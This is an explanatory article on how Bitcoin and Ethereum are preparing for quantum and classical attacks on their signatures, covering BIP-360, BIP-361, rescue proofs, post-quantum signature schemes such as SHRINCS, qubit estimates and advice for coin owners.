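*Pay-to-Merkle-Root (P2MR)* (Beast, Heilman and Duke, 2024) proposes a new address type, BIP-360, a cut-down version of Taproot. The owner of a Taproot coin can spend it by signing with the private key that matches a public key visible on the ledger, or by meeting one of several conditions that the ledger stores only as a combined hash. P2MR removes the visible key and keeps the hashed conditions.

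Beast and colleagues mainly had quantum computers in mind, but they also mention future mathematical attacks on elliptic curves, and hiding the key helps equally against both. The protection ends when the owner spends, as it does with Bitcoin's older hashed addresses. Unlike those addresses, P2MR lets developers add a new signature scheme to the conditions later, though the proposal itself doesn't contain one. P2MR payments are also somewhat larger, with at least 135 bytes of signature data for each coin spent, compared with 66 for a simple Taproot payment.

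Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Advances Toward Quantum Resistance with BIP 360 and New P2MR Output* reported that editors had merged BIP-360 into the official collection in February 2026. The July version was still a draft, and there is no activation date.

### BIP-361 and coins that nobody moves

Safer addresses don't help coins that stay in the old ones. In July 2025 Jameson Lopp, who works on Bitcoin security, put forward a deadline for moving them. Under Lopp (2025), *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, people who missed it would "certainly lose access" to their funds. The plan became BIP-361 in 2026, and its terms have since softened. Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*, now propose two phases:

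- About three years after activation, the network would refuse new payments to vulnerable addresses.
- Two years after that, an ordinary ECDSA or Schnorr signature would no longer be enough to spend a coin. The owner would also need a rescue proof, which a thief who had computed the private key could not produce.

BIP-361 is also a draft. It depends on a proposal for post-quantum signatures that it lists as "TBD", so its five-year timeline has not started.

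Critics reacted angrily to the version published in April, which froze the coins first and left the rescue for a later phase. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Faces Quantum Risk* quotes the head of business development at Metaplanet, a Japanese company that holds bitcoin: "We have to steal people's money to prevent their money from being stolen." People bought bitcoin on the understanding that nobody could stop them spending it. Some owners could miss even a five-year deadline, for instance because they are in prison or have inherited a wallet they don't know about.

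Lopp accepts that promise and argues that a thief would break it too. In *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin*, he extends the saying "not your keys, not your coins" with a corollary, "your keys, only your coins". Once strangers can compute the keys, leaving the rules unchanged gives the coins to whoever computes them first. According to the Thai news site MGR Online, Lopp doesn't like BIP-361 and wrote it because he thought the alternatives were worse.

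A working rescue proof would greatly weaken the objection. Most wallets built since 2012 derive all their keys by repeatedly hashing a single seed, which owners usually back up as a list of words. A thief who calculates one private key from its public key can't reverse the hash to find the key it was derived from. The owner knows that earlier key and can use a zero-knowledge proof to show this without revealing it. Because the method relies on a hash function to stop the thief, it should work as well against a classical attack on the curve as against a quantum one.

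In July 2026 the quantum security company Project Eleven, working with the developer Jim Posen, showed a prototype that produced such a proof in 243 milliseconds on a laptop. MGR Online reports that checking it took 40 milliseconds. Nobody has audited the prototype, it doesn't support Taproot, and it can't rescue any coins until Bitcoin's rules change.

It would never help with the oldest coins. Nakamoto's wallet software generated each key separately, so the owner of a coin from 2009 has no higher key they could prove they know. Lopp and colleagues know of no other secret that would distinguish such an owner from a thief. They support a separate proposal to limit how quickly anyone can spend these coins. Thieves could still take them, but the coins would reach the market slowly. About 1.7 million BTC are in the oldest format, and most of the owners have probably lost their keys or died.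 Bitcoin's users will have to choose between freezing those coins and letting somebody steal them, and they have not yet agreed on either.

### Signatures that could take over

Replacing the signature scheme is harder than adding an address type because every known post-quantum signature is larger than a Schnorr signature, and most are far larger. Block space is limited, so with larger signatures, fewer payments fit in each block. The payment rates below are Nick's estimates if everyone on the network uses the same scheme.

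| Scheme | Signature, bytes | Payments per second | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr, in use today | 64 | 6.5 | elliptic curve logarithms |
| ML-DSA, middle version | 3,309 | about 0.5 | structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA | about 7,900 | 0.36 | a hash function |
| SLH-DSA adapted for Bitcoin | 4,496 | 0.60 | a hash function |
| SHRINCS, compact signatures | about 580 | up to 3 | a hash function and a counter that never repeats |
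| SQIsign, largest version | about 300 | up to 3.6 | isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves |

The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, 38 times the size of today's signatures. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Foundation Isn't Waiting for Quantum Computers to Become a Threat* cites a warning from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, that a test version of the Solana network reportedly slowed by about 90% when it used post-quantum signatures.

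SQIsign looks best on size, but Nick considers its assumptions much less mature than those behind lattice schemes and sees a real risk that someone will break them. Exame's *Ethereum faz grande mudança em cripto para se preparar* (2026) reported in August that Drake counted SQIsign and HAWK among the schemes that had suffered setbacks that summer.

Hash-based signatures can be made much smaller when each key has to produce fewer of them. Modern schemes combine many of Lamport's one-time sets of secret numbers under one public key, and a signature gets longer as the number of sets grows. SLH-DSA allows 2^64 signatures per key, but a careful bitcoin owner needs only one or a few. SHRINCS, which Nick helped design at Blockstream, makes the first few signatures very short and keeps a long one in reserve.

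The wallet has to count how many short signatures it has made. If it uses the same count for two different payments, anyone who sees both can forge a third. That could easily happen on a phone or laptop, because restoring an old backup also restores an old count. Nick would therefore use short signatures mainly on dedicated devices whose count never leaves them. If the device breaks, its replacement uses the long signatures.

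Nick describes SHRINCS as ready for production and has demonstrated it on Liquid, a separate network that Blockstream developed. The working group behind it, which includes Nick, was more cautious on 26 August. The announcement of the first draft specification, conduition's *SHRINCS* (2026), warned against using it in production. The draft lacked a security proof and test data, and the group did not yet consider it ready to submit as a BIP. Its short signatures start at 548 bytes, and its reserve signatures take 5,777 bytes, about 90 times the size of a present Bitcoin signature. The developer Antoine Riard replied that some systems built on top of Bitcoin could not easily keep a shared count and would have to set aside enough money to pay the fees on the reserve signatures.

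Taproot took 22 months to get from BIP numbers to activation. If a signature proposal got its number in the middle of 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would take effect in the spring of 2029. If BIP-361 started at the same time, its final phase would arrive in 2034. Neither date is a forecast, since fear could speed up the process and the argument over frozen coins could delay it for years.

### How the lattice papers changed the choice

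Blockstream's researchers preferred hash-based signatures well before Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November. Kudinov and Nick (2025), in *Hash-based Signature Schemes for Bitcoin*, argued that these signatures need only assumptions similar to those Bitcoin already relies on. If SHA-256 failed badly, mining and addresses would be in trouble whatever signatures people used, whereas a lattice scheme would add a separate assumption that could also fail.

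Anthropic's attack makes ML-DSA no easier to forge today, but Bitcoin needs a signature scheme that will stay secure for a long time. A browser maker can replace a scheme it no longer trusts in an update a few months later, whereas Bitcoin needs years, and some owners leave their coins untouched for decades. Doubts about the long-term security of structured lattices therefore matter more for Bitcoin than for the web. COINTURK's *Ethereum Foundation, AI tehdidine karşı ağ geçişini hızlandırabilir* reported on 2 December that Drake thought the result supported the cautious approach of both Bitcoin and Ethereum.

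Lattices also offer little in return for the extra risk. ML-DSA's signatures are smaller than the adapted SLH-DSA's, but its public keys are so much larger that Nick estimates it would allow fewer payments per second. Lattices might eventually preserve some conveniences of Schnorr keys, which let a shop generate new receiving addresses without having the private keys at hand and let several owners produce one joint signature. Those features depend on the same kind of mathematical structure that attackers look for, and hash-based schemes lack it. Researchers have built a lattice scheme that keeps the address feature, but its signatures take 20 kilobytes.

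Nobody has proved that hash functions are secure either. Attackers have had less to exploit in them, and no result published by early December showed that AI had changed this.

### The quantum timetable

Bitcoin's developers made all these plans with quantum computers in mind, and they could roughly estimate from several numbers how much time they had.

At the end of March 2026, Google's researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could compute a Bitcoin private key. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer must combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. The *quantum resistance* page on Ethereum's website gives Google's figure as roughly 1,200 logical qubits, which is about 400 physical qubits for each. Bloomberg Law's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) reported that Google's estimate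 was lower than many earlier ones and that the researchers did not suggest such a machine existed.

A later paper from Caltech and the company Oratomic lowered the figure to as few as 10,000 physical qubits, according to Project Eleven. Its design uses individual atoms as qubits and would run much more slowly than Google's chips, so it would threaten coins whose public keys are already exposed before it threatened unconfirmed payments.

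In September, researchers published an improved circuit for one of the main operations in the attack. Google had kept its circuit secret but released software that could check and score other people's, and more than 100 contributors competed to beat Google's score. Each score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that take up much of the running time. The Block reported that the best score fell by 86% in about two months, to less than half of Google's. The winning circuit needed 1,151 logical qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare took part, concluded that every forecast of when quantum computers will break Bitcoin's signatures should be moved earlier.

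That goes too far, because the circuit still needs nearly as many logical qubits as Google's estimate, although a later entry needed only 813. The circuit would therefore reduce the attack's running time more than the size of the machine. The paper also leaves out error correction, and building the hardware is the hard part.

Existing machines fall far short of these estimates. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, about 1/4,800 of the number in Google's estimate. Caltech physicists held 6,100 atoms in an array in 2025, more than half the number in the lower estimate, but they did not run an error-corrected calculation on them. Giancarlo Lelli solved the record 15-bit key in April 2026, seven months after someone else solved a 6-bit key, and won one bitcoin from Project Eleven for it. A laptop can find a 15-bit key almost instantly by trying all 32,767 possibilities.

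Google plans to finish its own migration by 2029, and the US government moved its target from 2035 to 2030. A Bitcoin timetable that ended in 2034 would miss both deadlines.

A classical attack would need no new machine, so nobody could use these numbers to predict one. BIP-360 assumes that early quantum computers will be too slow to attack a payment while it waits in the queue, so it hides stored keys first and leaves new signatures for later. A classical method might have no slow early stage. Its speed would depend on the mathematics and on how many chips the attacker could rent.

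Developers can best prepare for such a surprise by finishing as much of the work as they can beforehand. If nodes already had a tested signature scheme and a rescue proof, the network could stop accepting old signatures within days of a theft, and most owners could recover their coins afterwards. Doing so today, without those tools, would lock out nearly everyone.

### Ethereum's plan for 2029

The Ethereum Foundation set out its plan on Monday 23 November, four days before K33's note and more than a week before the US agencies' warning. According to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'* (2026), the foundation now worries more about AI than about quantum computers. Models find flaws in widely used software faster than people can review them, and they have begun to improve on decades-old algorithms. The foundation cautioned, The Block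 reported, that this did not mean AI can or will break the assumptions behind cryptography.

Much of the urgency therefore concerns ordinary programming errors. New signatures require a lot of new code, and an attacker with a good AI model could find a mistake in it long before anyone solves the logarithm problem. The foundation has doubled the team that checks Ethereum's core software.

The Ethereum Foundation aims to move Ethereum to hash-based cryptography by the end of 2029. The work covers users' wallets, the data that other networks store on Ethereum, and the signatures of validators, who do the job that miners do in Bitcoin. Drake has proposed December 2028, and Ethlabs, a nonprofit started by former foundation researchers, wants 2027. The foundation will review the date in January. It wrote, "This upgrade is harder than the Merge, and we have less time," referring to the 2022 upgrade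 that replaced mining with validators.

Ethereum researchers have also recommended a post-quantum hash function, Keccak-256. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash* reports that they compared it with five others. BLAKE3 was the fastest, but cryptographers have studied it less. The Ethereum Foundation had for years backed Poseidon, a newer function designed to be efficient in zero-knowledge proofs, until better proof systems made conventional functions fast enough. The researchers rejected SHA-256 partly because some hash-based signatures need a function whose output behaves as if it were random in every respect, which SHA-256's design doesn't provide by itself. Keccak-256 has been studied for nearly 20 years, and Ethereum already uses it for addresses.

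SHRINCS uses a shortened form of SHA-256, the function Bitcoin already uses. The two groups followed the same principle but chose different functions.

Ethereum has no central authority either, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes itself as a coordinator that does not set the protocol's direction. But Ethereum's developers are used to frequent changes. They made three major ones in under two years, according to Denar, while Bitcoin has had none since 2021. Ethereum's developers could still miss the deadline. Protocol Guild, which funds many of them, has warned that a lack of money could slow upgrades.

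### What owners can do now

Until the rules change, bitcoin owners can't use post-quantum signatures for their coins in the ordinary way. But they can keep their public keys hidden, as in Drake's bunker mode, by holding coins at unused addresses that don't begin with bc1p, the prefix for Taproot. Beast and colleagues point out that the keys can still leak through an extended public key, or xpub, which many owners give to an accounting or portfolio service so it can track all their balances. Anyone who obtains the xpub can work out the public keys behind the addresses it covers, even if none has appeared on the ledger.

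Institutions have a few more options. Daodu (2026), in *What Bitcoin's New Quantum-Resistant Transactions Mean for Holders*, reported on 2 December that Fireblocks, a custody technology supplier, had unveiled a way to prepare quantum-resistant Bitcoin transactions without a network upgrade. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, declared a "Code Red" to speed up the exchange's post-quantum work. Exchanges can protect their internal systems this way, but their customers' bitcoin still depends on the signatures everyone else uses.

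Moving coins in a hurry can put them at greater risk. A small test payment from an address, for example, exposes the coins left there. It is safer to test the new wallet first, by restoring it from its backup phrase and checking that the same addresses appear, and then to empty the old address in one payment. The backup phrase may also become more important, since a rescue proof would be useless to someone who had lost it.

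Moving coins also reveals the old address's public key while the payment waits for a block. That risk is worth taking for coins whose public keys are already exposed. An owner whose coins are at a fresh, hashed address gains nothing by sending them to another one, and would lose them if someone could already compute private keys from public keys within minutes.
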